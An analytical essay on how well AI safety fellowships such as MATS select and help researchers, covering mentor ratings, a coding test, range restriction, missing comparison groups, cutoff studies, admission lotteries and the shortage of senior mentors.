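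One way to separate a fellow's ability from their mentor's contribution would be to look at the first paper each fellow writes without their mentor. Another would be to compare fellows who had the same mentor, since they had similar access to good ideas. Neither is perfect, because a fellow may sensibly keep working with a good mentor and would look less independent as a result.

### What a mentor's rating captures

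Mentors see things that publications don't show, such as whether a fellow noticed a flaw in an experiment or gave up on a bad idea in time. MATS asks mentors to rate fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its mission. In principle, the ratings would show whether a brilliant experimenter knows little about AI safety.

Fellows who score high on one of the four mentor ratings tend to score high on the others. MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* combined the ratings into the single scale that captured as much as possible of the differences between fellows. In each of the four cohorts from 6.0 to 9.0, this scale captured between 60% and 69% of the variation. It would have captured a little over 25% if the ratings had been unrelated.

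MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow's work rates everything about them highly. But some fellows may be better at all four skills, since a fellow who knows the field well will probably choose better experiments. MATS could help tell these explanations apart by having two people who worked with the same fellow rate them independently. If both agreed on which skills were strongest, that would suggest the ratings capture differences between skills as well as an overall impression.

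Mentors' ratings also barely agree with the other measure of quality that MATS collects during the programme, reviewers' scores for a research plan that each fellow writes. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between the two of 0.23 in MATS 7.0, 0.11 in 8.0 and 0.06 in 9.0. A correlation of 1 would mean that they always rose together, and 0 that they had no consistent relationship. Correlations between the plan scores and whether a fellow later published were between −0.03 and 0.08.

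These results don't show which measure is wrong. Experiments could fail even if the plan was excellent, or a reviewer could care about reducing risk while the mentor cares about getting the experiments done. But if different people rank highest on mentor ratings, reviewer scores and publication records, a programme can choose whichever measure makes it look good.

Average mentor ratings are also a poor way to track a programme over time. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports that the average stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across cohorts 6.0 to 9.0, with between 25% and 35% of fellows scoring at least 8. MATS infers that a change in how it reviewed applications for 9.0 didn't visibly improve the intake. That could be right, but mentors probably judge fellows against other recent fellows, so the average might not change even if fellows as a whole got better or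 worse.

### The coding test

Applicants to MATS 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0 took the same commercial coding test, made by CodeSignal. MATS used a statistic called AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well the test predicted admission. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

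The results in MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* were similar each time:

| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows with both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| 8.0 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| 9.0 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 71 |

MATS's coding test predicted moderately well who got in, partly because reviewers could see the scores and partly because MATS gave anyone caught cheating a zero. But among those who got in, people with higher scores didn't get better ratings. MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight.

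That may be the right decision, but a test can look useless among the people a programme used it to select. Statisticians call this range restriction. Suppose a test's scores correlate at 0.5 with later performance among all applicants, and a programme admits the top tenth by score. Those admitted will have such similar scores that the correlation among them falls to about 0.23. A study of 70 of them would have only an even chance of detecting that correlation.

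MATS used the coding test much more loosely than that, so its fellows' scores still varied a good deal. It may have mattered more that applicants with weak coding scores could get in only by being impressive in some other way, and those other strengths may have earned them good ratings later. The ratings for mission alignment fit this explanation. In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower mission alignment ratings, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. The weaker coders who got in were probably unusually committed, since learning to code seems unlikely to make people care less about AI safety.

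If MATS's overall judgement of applicants had a correlation of 0.5 with how well they would later do, I roughly estimate that selection would have reduced a true correlation of 0.2 between coding scores and ratings to about zero. A true correlation of 0.5 would have fallen only to 0.35 to 0.4, and MATS would probably have noticed it. So the coding test could be slightly useful for choosing among applicants, but it is very unlikely to be a strong predictor of what mentors value.

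### Predictions from the whole application

The rest of the application predicted mentors' ratings somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined coding scores, education and experience into a formula for each cohort, adding reviewers' scores for 8.0 and 9.0. The formulas explained 8% of the variance in mentors' ratings in 7.0, 34% in 8.0 and 26% in 9.0. The text describes all three figures as under 25%, which is true only of the first.

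Even these figures are probably too high, because MATS tested each formula on the same 55 to 67 people it was fitted to, and with so few people a formula can match some of the variation by luck. If the analysts used five features for 7.0 and nine for 8.0 and 9.0, as their description suggests, random numbers would have explained about 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation respectively. The standard correction for this leaves roughly nothing in 7.0, 24% in 8.0 and 12% in 9.0. Mentors' ratings therefore seem to depend mostly on things the application doesn't capture, such as how well the project and mentor suit the fellow.

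According to MATS, human reviewers' four scores alone explained 16% of the variance in the 8.0 cohort and 18% in the 9.0 cohort. A language model's counts of each applicant's skills at three levels explained 5% and 6%, about as much as random numbers would. MATS considers this comparison unfair because the full automated system used for summer 2026 also scores the quality of an applicant's experience.

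That full system produces a single score for applicants who want to do experimental work. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports that, among all 1,683 of them, the score predicted whether any mentor would rank an applicant as worth taking with an AUC of 0.82. Among the 791 who reached mentor review, the AUC was 0.68. Most of the difference arises because low-scoring applicants rarely reached a mentor, and so couldn't be ranked. The lower figure is the better guide to whether mentors agreed with the score.

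Some mentors' rankings matched the application score much more closely than others. MATS's *Convergent & exploratory analyses* found a median correlation of about 0.20 between the score and a mentor's ranking, and for some mentors the correlation was negative. Interpretability mentors put a lot of weight on mathematics and research skills, while mentors working on how to oversee and control AI systems cared more about software engineering and communication. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that 14 applicants who had failed the score stage still reached the next one through Neel Nanda's separate selection process, and that 57% of them were ranked, mostly through that process. A single score for research potential will miss people like these if different kinds of alignment work need different abilities.

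The closest thing to an outside check was a five-hour engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI researchers used for their joint stream. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of 0.05 between application and test scores among 87 people. But those 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, and the true correlation among them could plausibly be from −0.17 to 0.26. The test also measured engineering rather than research, so a good score wouldn't necessarily mean someone was a good researcher.

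Applications were better at predicting publications, with AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78. In cohorts 8.0 and 9.0, the strongest predictor was the score reviewers gave to an applicant's publication record, so the finding is largely that people who have published tend to publish again. The calculation for cohorts 6.0 to 8.0 also seems to have left out everyone who went on to an extension, which would exclude 154 of the 244 fellows, including most of those who published.

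Applicants for summer 2026 listed the kinds of AI safety activity they had taken part in, such as courses and research programmes. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* found that the number they listed barely predicted whether a mentor ranked them (AUC 0.53, where 0.5 is chance), although one excellent programme might still have helped. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* compared fellows in 9.0 by the type of referee they had. The 40 with a referee from academic machine learning had an average mentor rating of 7.2, against 7.7 for the other 46. The 32 with a referee from an AI safety organisation averaged 7.7, against 7.3 for the rest. Experience in AI safety may be better preparation, but two of the four ratings are about AI safety knowledge and commitment, which would favour people who had already worked in the field.

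Medicine has the same difficulty, though it selects far more people and has done so for much longer. In *A Critical Disconnect*, Burkhardt, Parekh and colleagues found that the factors used to select new doctors at five American emergency medicine training programmes did not correlate with the doctors' first-year performance. Range restriction also affects this comparison, because the programmes could assess only the doctors they had accepted.

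### Sixty junior researchers, rated twice

The mentors' ratings cover a few months at most. Lawrence Chan's post *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023), which argues that newcomers take rejection too seriously, includes a comparison over a longer period. A senior safety researcher, who wanted to remain anonymous, sent Chan ratings of 60 junior people they had met before 2021 who already cared about AI safety. The researcher rated each person twice on a ten-point scale, for how promising they had seemed at the time and how promising they seemed when the researcher did the exercise.

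The ratings rose by only 0.05 points on average, so the researcher had not been too harsh or too generous overall. But individual ratings often shifted by a point or more in either direction (the standard deviation of the change was 1.37). The two people who now seemed best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". People rated highest at first usually stayed promising or fell slightly, while those rated low varied more and tended to rise.

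A change of 1.37 is large, because most of the ratings were between 5 and 8. If each set of ratings had a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between them would be only about 0.06, and the first impressions would have been almost worthless. If it was 1.5, the correlation would be about 0.58, which is respectable for a single meeting. The post doesn't give these standard deviations, so we can't tell which is closer to the truth.

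The researcher also reconstructed the first ratings from memory, sometimes years later. People tend to adjust their memories of someone to fit how that person's career has gone, so the real first impressions were probably worse predictors than the reconstructed ones. The later ratings often relied on online searches for what the person had done, which would miss unpublished work at a company. Some people may also have really improved, in which case the first rating wasn't a mistake.

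Chan's post gives several examples of early judgements that proved wrong. In 2015, a workshop organiser told Chan that he probably wasn't good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. CHAI rejected Scott Emmons for an internship before he did his doctorate there. Beth Barnes, who went on to found METR, had hoped to extend a fixed-term role at an AI lab but was instead offered a very junior operations job. She later got into Redwood's bootcamp despite probably scoring below the usual threshold on its coding test. These examples include only people who succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how often rejections are wrong. Some of them are among the field's best-known researchers, though, and if a few people do much of the valuable work, even rare errors of this kind are serious.

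### Starting from the papers

All of these measures start with the people in a programme and assess how they did. It would be very useful to start instead from influential alignment papers and find out how their authors entered the field, but nobody seems to have done this. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, collected the field's literature and identified its prominent researchers, but didn't trace their routes. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, Nonlinear's set of interviews, traces routes for only eleven people, whom the interviewer didn't choose for their papers.

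*What holds AI safety together?* comes closest to answering this question. It mapped who had written papers with whom and found that researchers with more than one affiliation were especially important in connecting the field. They were less than 10% of all authors but more than 60% of the best-connected quarter. Most had moved between institutions in mid-career, and fewer were graduate students leaving for a first job elsewhere. This suggests that established researchers who change jobs matter more than the programmes' alumni lists imply.

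But a researcher's listed affiliation doesn't reliably show which route they took. A commenter pointed out that MATS alone has contributed to about 185 papers and that fellowships draw their mentors from universities and companies. The authors agreed that fellows might list their university on a paper they wrote during a fellowship, which would make universities look more central than they are. They had also checked their selection of papers against CHAI's recommended reading and a textbook by Dan Hendrycks, a CHAI alumnus, so using that selection to compare routes could favour CHAI.

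A study of routes could start with about 100 influential papers published between 2018 and 2024, which would leave two years to judge even the newest. Several panels could nominate them, including academics, theorists, and engineers who know which ideas companies have used. For each paper, the investigators would privately ask the authors who proposed the idea, who did the work and who could have been replaced. They would then follow the one or two people who mattered most.

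The researchers would need a comparison group, because finding that 30% of influential authors had done a fellowship would mean little if 30% of all alignment authors had too. For each influential author, they could choose someone who had written an ordinary alignment paper on a similar topic in the same year. Matching by year is essential because almost nobody who published a paper in 2018 could have done a fellowship first. With about 140 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if, say, 35% of influential authors and 20% of the others had done a fellowship.

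Everyone would then give a dated history of what they had read, studied and worked on, including programmes that had rejected them. The researchers would check each history against CVs and programme records. Interviewers shouldn't know which group a person belonged to, because they might press the famous ones harder for an interesting story. At 45 minutes each, 280 interviews would take 210 hours, or about six weeks of one person's time.

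## How much of this success would have happened anyway?

Nobody knows, because no AI safety programme seems to have published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part. Without one, a placement rate of 75% or 90% could reflect a large effect or almost none. From the indirect evidence, I'd guess that the most selective fellowships mostly speed up people who would have entered the field anyway, and bring in a smaller number who wouldn't have. The programmes could find out fairly easily, since they already hold the application records and most of what their applicants did next is public.

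### Seventeen programmes and no comparison group

In 2026 Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety and with no stake in any of the programmes, audited what 17 of them had published about their results. She used AI to find the claims and checked each figure against the live page. The 17 included MATS, ARENA, LASR Labs, BlueDot, AI Safety Camp, SPAR, Astra and the Anthropic fellowship, and some programmes that mainly prepare people for policy work.

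| What the programme had published | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost of each outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats beside its headline figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual estimated it by asking participants what they would have done otherwise. Thomas-Walters also noticed that the programmes with the highest placement rates explained them least. LASR Labs reported its 90% rate only in recruitment posts, and the Talos fellowship reported its 70% rate (58 of 83 alumni) only in an appeal for donations. MATS and ARENA published proper reports, with lower figures and a discussion of their limitations.

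She argues that each programme has a comparison group it has never used: the applicants it rejected, who are most of those who apply, and whose scores and contact details it keeps. This is true of the selective fellowships but less so of BlueDot's 2022 course and AI Safety Camp, which accepted most applicants and so rejected few strong ones.

The audit prompted ML4Good, which wasn't among the 17, to publish its impact assessment. Little else seems to have changed. I found no randomised trial or study of near-miss applicants from any AI safety programme since the audit.

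### From 80 placements to 10 extra researchers

Suppose a fellowship admits 100 people, and 18 months later 80 of them work in the field. The organisers can truthfully report a placement rate of 80%. They then look up the 100 rejected applicants who came closest to getting in, and find that 60 of them work in the field too. If the two groups were equally promising when they applied, about 60 of the fellows would be working in the field even without the fellowship, so it added about 20 people.

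Some of those 20 may have taken posts that equally good people would otherwise have filled. If half of them did, the field gained a net 10 researchers.

The cost per researcher depends heavily on which researchers are counted. If each place costs $50,000, the cohort of 100 costs $5 million. That is $62,500 for each fellow who ends up in the field, $250,000 for each person the fellowship brought into it, and $500,000 for each researcher the field gained. The fellowship could still be a good use of money at $500,000 per researcher, but a funder who divided the budget by the 80 fellows who end up in the field would underestimate that cost by a factor of eight.

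Following up near-miss applicants can reveal the 20 but not the 10, because it doesn't show who else wanted the jobs. Employers are more likely to know. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else reached the final round and what they would have done if the successful candidate hadn't applied. None of the programmes she audited had published anything on this. The closest she found was a statement from 80,000 Hours that 15 of its headhunting placements went to candidates the employer wasn't otherwise considering. How common displacement is depends largely on whether the field has a greater shortage of people or of jobs.

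### Fellows who would have come unpaid

Thomas-Walters thought the most significant result in MATS's 2024 alumni survey might be that 30% of respondents would have attended without a stipend. Someone willing to do months of full-time research unpaid is highly motivated and probably has enough money to spend time looking for another way in. A programme full of such people will have a high placement rate even if it teaches them nothing.

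The survey answer doesn't prove this, though. A person might be willing to come unpaid because they badly need a mentor and can't find one elsewhere, in which case the programme could matter more to them than to a fellow who came partly for the money. Some of the other 70%, who didn't say they would attend for free, might have stayed in well-paid jobs outside the field without the MATS stipend. So I would treat the 30% as a reason to suspect a large selection effect, but not as an estimate of its size.

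MATS has also become much harder to get into. It accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022 and made offers to 5.7% in summer 2026. The more applicants a programme has to choose from, the more likely it is that the people it picks would have done well anyway. If the placement rate stays at 75% or 80% while admissions get tougher, the programme could be adding less per person, although competition for jobs has probably increased too.

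In a comment on the AI Safety Camp assessment, Kidd, of MATS, thought that without a programme like MATS, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research hub and hope that a mentor answered their emails. He also said that many applicants MATS rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find better options. If he is right, applicants whom MATS narrowly rejected are a good comparison group, because they are capable people who have to try the route he described.

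### How a cutoff study works

In the invented example, the fellows and the near-misses were equally promising. Real fellows would probably be somewhat better on average, since the programme preferred them. A method called regression discontinuity can correct for this if the programme scores its applicants and admits everyone above a cutoff.

1. The investigators choose an outcome, such as working full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, and look it up for applicants on both sides of the cutoff.
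2. They plot the outcome against the application score. The line will usually slope upwards, because stronger applicants do better whether or not they get in.
3. They fit one line to the people just above the cutoff and another to the people just below it.
4. They extend both lines to the cutoff itself. Someone who scored a hair above it should be almost identical to someone who scored a hair below, so any jump between the lines is probably due to the programme.
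5. They check that nothing else jumps at the same point. If people just above the cutoff already had many more publications when they applied, reviewers may have nudged their favourites over the line.

Suppose the fraction of near-misses who enter the field rises steadily from 54% at the lowest scores to 66% at the cutoff, averaging 60%. Among the fellows, it rises steadily from 74% at the cutoff to 86% at the highest scores, averaging 80%. Comparing the averages gives an effect of 20 percentage points, but the jump at the cutoff is only 8 points. The other 12 points arise because the fellows were stronger applicants.

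Some near-miss applicants will get in later, which makes the programme look less effective than it is. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Investigators can correct for this by dividing the jump in outcomes at the admissions cutoff by the jump in participation there. If 90% of the people just above the cutoff took part, and 20% of those just below it eventually did, participation jumps by 70 points. A 14-point jump in the share of people entering the field would then imply that taking part raised a person's chance of entering it by 20 points.

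Applicants who narrowly miss a place at MATS are strong candidates for LASR Labs or Astra, and may do one of those fellowships instead. Comparing them with MATS fellows would then measure how much better MATS is than the next best programme. A difference close to zero could mean that the fellowships are interchangeable, even if doing one is much more useful than doing none.

MATS has a numerical cutoff, but it comes too early in the process to be much use for estimating the program's effect. In summer 2026, an application score decided who could apply to mentors, and MATS found that mentors ranked almost nobody from the lowest-scoring tenths of those who passed. Applicants just above the cutoff therefore had hardly any more chance of a fellowship than those just below it. The decision that matters comes later, on each mentor's list, between the last person who gets an offer and the first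 person on the waiting list. A study of MATS would have to combine dozens of these short lists.

### Dutch scientists who just missed a grant

In *The Matthew effect in science funding*, Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) studied a Dutch national programme that gives €250,000 grants to recent doctoral graduates and funds everyone above a fixed threshold in each competition. They used its review scores to compare applicants ranked one or two places above the threshold with those ranked one or two places below it.

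| Later outcome | Just missed the grant | Just won the grant |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Was a full professor in 2018 | 19% | 28% |

Over the next eight years, the narrow winners also received about €180,000 more in research funding than the narrow losers, not counting the original grant. But Bol and colleagues found no jump at the threshold in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two.

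The same could be true of an alignment fellowship. A fellow with a well-known programme on their résumé and a reference from a famous mentor might get a job ahead of an equally good applicant who just missed out, and then do no better work than that applicant would have done. This would look like a success in a cutoff study that measured only jobs, so such studies should also measure research output, and ideally have experts judge the work without knowing who had been a fellow.

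However, the Dutch result may understate how much winning a fellowship would affect output in alignment. All of the applicants had doctorates, and the narrow losers mostly stayed in academia, where they could keep publishing. A software engineer who is turned down for a fellowship may go back to a job that leaves no time for research.

Part of the career effect came from narrow losers applying for mid-career grants less often than narrow winners. Among those who applied, about a quarter of the losers and about 44% of the winners won one. If the losers had applied as often as the winners, with their success rate unchanged, about 15% of all narrow losers would have won a grant instead of 10%, closing nearly a third of the gap with the winners.

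If rejection from a fellowship discourages people who would otherwise have kept trying, the gap between fellows and near-misses will overstate the fellowship's effect on the field. The gap will include harm to the near-misses as well as benefit to the fellows, and that harm would not have happened without the fellowship.

The Dutch gap also seems to be unusually large. Across 14 funding programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America, 26% of people who won an early grant went on to win a later one, compared with 15% of those who didn't. Among applicants close to the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. So most of the 11-point gap came from differences between the applicants. A fellowship's raw placement rate may therefore be a poor measure of its effect.

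### How many people a study would need

Suppose the true rates are 80% for fellows and 60% for near-misses. A simple comparison needs about 82 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the near-miss rate is instead 75%, it needs about 1,100 in each group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

A cutoff study needs even more people because it has to estimate the value of each fitted line at the cutoff, where the line ends and the estimate is least precise. If scores are spread evenly on both sides of the cutoff, it needs about four times as many people for the same precision.

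| True rates | Simple comparison, per group | Cutoff study, per side |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 82 | About 330 |
| 80% and 75% | About 1,100 | About 4,400 |

The method works well when there are enough applicants. *Marginal Returns to Public Universities* (2025) uses admission records from all 35 public universities in Texas. It finds that barely getting in made a typical student 12 percentage points more likely to complete a bachelor's degree, and that these students eventually earned 8% more than those who barely missed out. AI safety programmes are much smaller. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people at a time, so it would need about six rounds to reach 82 fellows.

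Thomas-Walters therefore proposes that programmes pool their records. They would have to agree on what counts as working in AI safety, which would be an improvement in itself. The pooled result would be an average across programmes, so it could show whether selective fellowships tend to work but not whether MATS works better than Pivotal. Kairos is building a database for sharing information about participants and applicants who consent, which may provide some of the infrastructure.

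MATS could get a useful answer by itself by comparing the share of its fellows who enter the field with the share of people on its waiting list who do. The summer 2026 cohort had 120 fellows, with about 63 more people on the waiting list. With groups of that size, a simple comparison would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60%. Three such cohorts could detect a gap of about 11 percentage points. The comparison would favour MATS, because the fellows include the mentors' first choices. If the gap were still small, it would be hard to argue that MATS greatly increases the number of people who enter the field.

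The study would cost little because investigators could find most of the outcomes on LinkedIn, staff pages and conference websites. They would need either past applicants' consent or a documented legal reason for using the data, since people applied for a place, not to take part in a study. They should also publish their definitions and planned analysis before looking at the results. Otherwise, as one commenter on the audit pointed out, a programme could analyse the data privately and release the results only if they looked good. The people who classify each job shouldn't know who was a fellow, so investigators should first remove any mention of the fellowship from each profile.

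### The conference study

The nearest thing to a controlled study of this kind of recruitment is Fodor and Tidmarsh's (2024) study of EAGxAustralia 2023, an effective altruism conference in Melbourne. They were on its organising committee. They surveyed attendees and people on the mailing list who didn't attend, once around the time of the conference and again about six months later, then compared how much each group had changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, works even if the groups start at different levels, provided they would have changed by the same amount without the conference.

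Fodor and Tidmarsh found only one significant difference across 20 numerical measures, which included donations, number of friends in the community and how recently people had applied for a job at an effective altruism organisation. Donations fell by A$1,263 among people who did not attend and rose by A$43 among those who did. Fodor and Tidmarsh think this difference is spurious. Three large donors in the comparison group accounted for most of it, probably because they gave once a year and the six months covered by the second survey missed their donations. Testing 20 measures at the 5% level would also produce about one false positive on average if attendance had no effect.

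This result conflicts with attendees' usual reports that these conferences affect them a lot. If enjoyment inflates those reports, it could also inflate the effects that alumni report in AI safety surveys.

But the study was too small to show that the conference did nothing. Only 78 people completed both surveys, including about 15% of the conference's attendees. A commenter calculated that a study of this size had about a 23% chance of detecting a change of 0.2 points on the scales for attitudes and behaviour, and that it would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance. The groups were also already very different. Attendees had 12.9 friends in the community on average, compared with 4.9 for the others, and had applied for jobs and grants much more recently. People at such different stages of their careers might have changed differently even without the conference.

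The survey could also easily have missed a few large career changes. If the conference transformed the careers of 2% of its attendees, the study would probably have included one such person or none. The staff who support these conferences say that most of the value probably comes from a few such cases, and they didn't expect the study to change their strategy.

Still, the whole project cost about A$4,000 and took about 100 hours of work. A programme with a multimillion-dollar budget could afford one several times larger.

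### Is MATS trying to add people or to speed them up?

Kidd responded to the audit by saying that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible. He said it deliberately selects the strongest applicants, many of whom would get there eventually, and doesn't expect every placement to depend on the program. He argued that these people would go somewhere better if they could, because MATS pays less and is less prestigious than a full-time job at an organisation such as Redwood or METR.

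This shows that MATS was the best option fellows had when they accepted, but not how long they would have had to wait for a better one. In a statement that Kidd quoted, Hoogland, of Timaeus, said an agenda like developmental interpretability would probably have existed anyway, "but we probably accelerated it by more than a year".

Bringing people into the field sooner can add a lot of research. In the invented example, 60 of the 80 successful fellows would have entered the field anyway. If the fellowship brought each of them in six months sooner, it added 30 years of research. If the other 20 each stay for five years, they add 100 years, so earlier entry accounts for a bit less than a quarter of the total. Kidd thinks human-level AI may be only a few years away. If only the next three years matter, the 20 extra people add 60 years, and earlier entry accounts for a third. Displacement would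 reduce both gains, since people who arrive early, like the 20 extra people, can take posts from others.

Helping people enter the field sooner is a reasonable goal, and MATS could measure whether it does so. Thomas-Walters pointed out that investigators could compare how long fellows and narrowly rejected applicants took to get their first job in the field. They should follow both groups for longer than the 18 months she suggests. If 80% of fellows and 60% of rejected applicants had found jobs in the field after 18 months, but 82% and 80% had after three years, the fellowship would mostly have sped people up. Investigators who checked only at 18 months would mistake the 20-point gap for people who would not have entered the field without the fellowship.

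Other benefits wouldn't show up in such a study. Employers can infer that someone who got into a competitive programme is probably good, which saves them time when hiring. Thomas-Walters agreed that this was a real service, and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person. MATS would still have some value to employers if it stopped training fellows and only published the list of people its mentors had chosen.

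### Kidd's objections to a trial

Much of the debate was about a stronger design than the audit's. A commenter with a background in global health suggested that MATS randomise admission among its best applicants for one round, then follow everyone for several years. Kidd doubted that the benefits would justify the drawbacks. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and he considers the mentors, not the fellows, to be MATS's main client. The best mentors want to work only with the best applicants, and MATS can't make them accept others.

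He also thought the results would come too late. The most important outcomes, such as new organisations and leading roles in research teams, typically appear 6 to 18 months after the programme, and he believes every cohort counts when there may be little time left. Picking even slightly worse fellows could waste the time of people the field can't replace.

These are fair objections to randomising a whole cohort. They don't apply to looking up past applicants, as Thomas-Walters replied, because the mentors have already chosen and no fellow would lose a place. The delay isn't a problem either, because by December 2026 about 18 months had passed since MATS chose its summer 2025 fellows, and longer for earlier cohorts. MATS already tracks what its fellows publish, and would need to run the same search for the applicants who just missed out.

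Kidd also argued that Coefficient Giving's unpublished investigations of MATS might be better than an independent evaluation, because judging the impact of alignment work takes technical and strategic knowledge that few professional evaluators have. Experts disagree, for example, about whether training models on human feedback has made AI safer or more dangerous. He later clarified that he would prefer an independent analysis if a capable team did it, and would like to see one.

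Expert knowledge is essential for judging the quality of a fellow's research, but much less important for finding out whether applicants who narrowly missed a place ended up in the same jobs as fellows. The funder may have investigated this too, but outsiders can't tell because its investigations are private. A grantmaker also has to answer a different question, whether a programme is the best available use of its money. It could reasonably fund MATS on a hunch about its best alumni without estimating the average effect.

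### The few exceptional fellows

I find it harder to answer the objection that a cutoff study compares only the weakest people who got in with the strongest who didn't. The ML4Good rater who expects the top three participants to outweigh the other 12 agreed that the 15th and 16th applicants are usually about equally good. But no applicant who narrowly missed a place is comparable to the top three, so the study would not measure most of what the organisers care about.

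Thomas-Walters replied that exceptional applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. Their work may be very valuable, but the programme may deserve little credit for it. The programme could have the most effect on the careers of applicants near the cutoff.

She is probably right about who enters the field. Hobbhahn, for example, was already committed to it before he joined MATS. But his account of founding Apollo suggests that a programme can greatly affect what an exceptional person does next, even if they would have become a researcher anyway.

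Even a small effect on such a person can be worth a lot. Suppose one fellow's career will be as valuable as those of 50 ordinary researchers. If the fellowship adds one productive year to the ten they would have had anyway, it adds a tenth to their career, or the equivalent of five ordinary careers. That is half of the 10 researchers the field gained in the invented example, but counting placements would show no gain from this person.

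The cutoff study would still help a funder decide whether a programme should take 70 people instead of 60, because the extra ten would come from just below the current cutoff. It would be much less useful for deciding whether the programme should exist. For that, investigators would also need detailed histories of the most successful alumni. They could ask the founders of each new organisation how they met, what they had planned to do otherwise, and whether anyone else was close to starting the same thing. They should check the answers against colleagues' accounts and old emails, since founders, like anyone, may embellish.

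Some exceptional people may be near the cutoff, since first impressions of junior researchers can be badly wrong. But a study would need a very large sample to include more than a handful of them.

### A lottery for the last places

MATS could randomise some offers in a way that would avoid most of Kidd's objections. In summer 2026, for instance, it could have made 86 of its 126 offers in the usual way and filled the other 40 places by lot from 80 applicants whom mentors were willing to take. A mentor with one place left would name two acceptable applicants, and MATS would choose between them by coin toss. No mentor would have to accept someone they had turned down, and the strongest applicants would get in as usual.

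Each cohort's lottery would produce 40 fellows and 40 near-misses who differed only by luck. Three cohorts, or one year, would give 120 people in each group, which is more than the 82 per group needed to tell 80% from 60% and far fewer than a cutoff study would need. Applicants who lost the lottery could still reapply or join another programme, so MATS would have to track who did.

Some applicants would dislike losing a place to chance, and commenters on the audit disagreed about whether a lottery would be unfair. One suggested that it might seem fairer if the programme explained in advance that it couldn't reliably rank applicants who were so close in quality, and gave those who lost the draw a certificate confirming that they had been good enough. That could also reduce the discouragement seen among the Dutch scientists.

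Small organisations have run randomised trials of career support. Animal Advocacy Careers, which helps people find work improving the lives of animals, ran two and registered its plans for both in advance. One tested a one-hour advising call similar to those 80,000 Hours offers, and the other tested an online course of about nine weeks. The organisation interpreted the results as tentative evidence that both services helped, though problems with the method kept it from drawing firm conclusions.

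## Is the field short of the people these routes supply?

The field is mostly not short of them, because most of the programmes train juniors. By late 2025, employers in technical AI safety had far more junior applicants than they could take on, and too few senior researchers to supervise the ones they hired. Counting new researchers therefore overstates how much an extra graduate adds to the field, unless that person can work with little supervision or will soon be able to supervise others.

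### People, mentors, money and posts

Suppose a field has money for 100 junior posts, 300 juniors looking for work, and 20 senior researchers who can each supervise four of them. It can employ only 80 juniors, because there is no one to supervise the rest. Training more juniors wouldn't change that number, but each new supervisor would let the field hire four more, until the money ran out at 100. If only 60 juniors were looking for work, training another would add a researcher.

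A larger pool of applicants can still help by giving employers more choice. If ability follows a normal curve, doubling the applicants for a post from 100 to 200 raises the expected ability of the best one by about a quarter of a standard deviation. That could matter a lot in a field where a few people do much of the valuable work. But employers gain only if they can recognise the best applicant, and MATS's data suggest that it is very hard to do so from an application.

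### What 23 employers and funders told MATS

John Teichman's interviews from late 2025 are the best recent evidence on what limits organisations' growth. According to MATS Research, a major limit for technical organisations was the number of senior people who could mentor others. Even organisations with money to spend could give each senior researcher only a few juniors before the quality of supervision fell. Some larger organisations had the capacity to grow, but internal headcount limits held them back.

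Organisations that can't spare time for training hire people who need very little of it. They also become afraid of hiring mistakes, which helps explain why they place so much value on having already worked with a candidate. If they haven't, they want a reference from a colleague they respect. Ordinary academic references are of little use, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Some interviewees found even a three-month fellowship too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would produce less research but let them assess four or five times as many people.

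MATS benefits if funders believe that employers need fellowships to find and vouch for people, and it published these findings alongside an appeal for donations. Its director, Kidd, helped edit them. But the reported shortage of supervisors is easier to believe, because it is an awkward finding for an organisation that mostly trains juniors. The interviews don't show how many posts went unfilled for lack of a supervisor.

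In an earlier report on the same subject, published in May 2024, MATS sorted researchers into "iterators", who run experiments on an existing agenda, "connectors", who create new agendas, and "amplifiers", who manage and support other people's work. Teichman thinks the categories have held up but that demand is shifting. In 2024 there was little demand for connectors, because a typical organisation had one founder with an agenda and everyone else worked on it. By late 2025 employers still mostly wanted iterators, but a majority of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI took over routine experiments. MATS hasn't formally checked the 2024 report's predictions.

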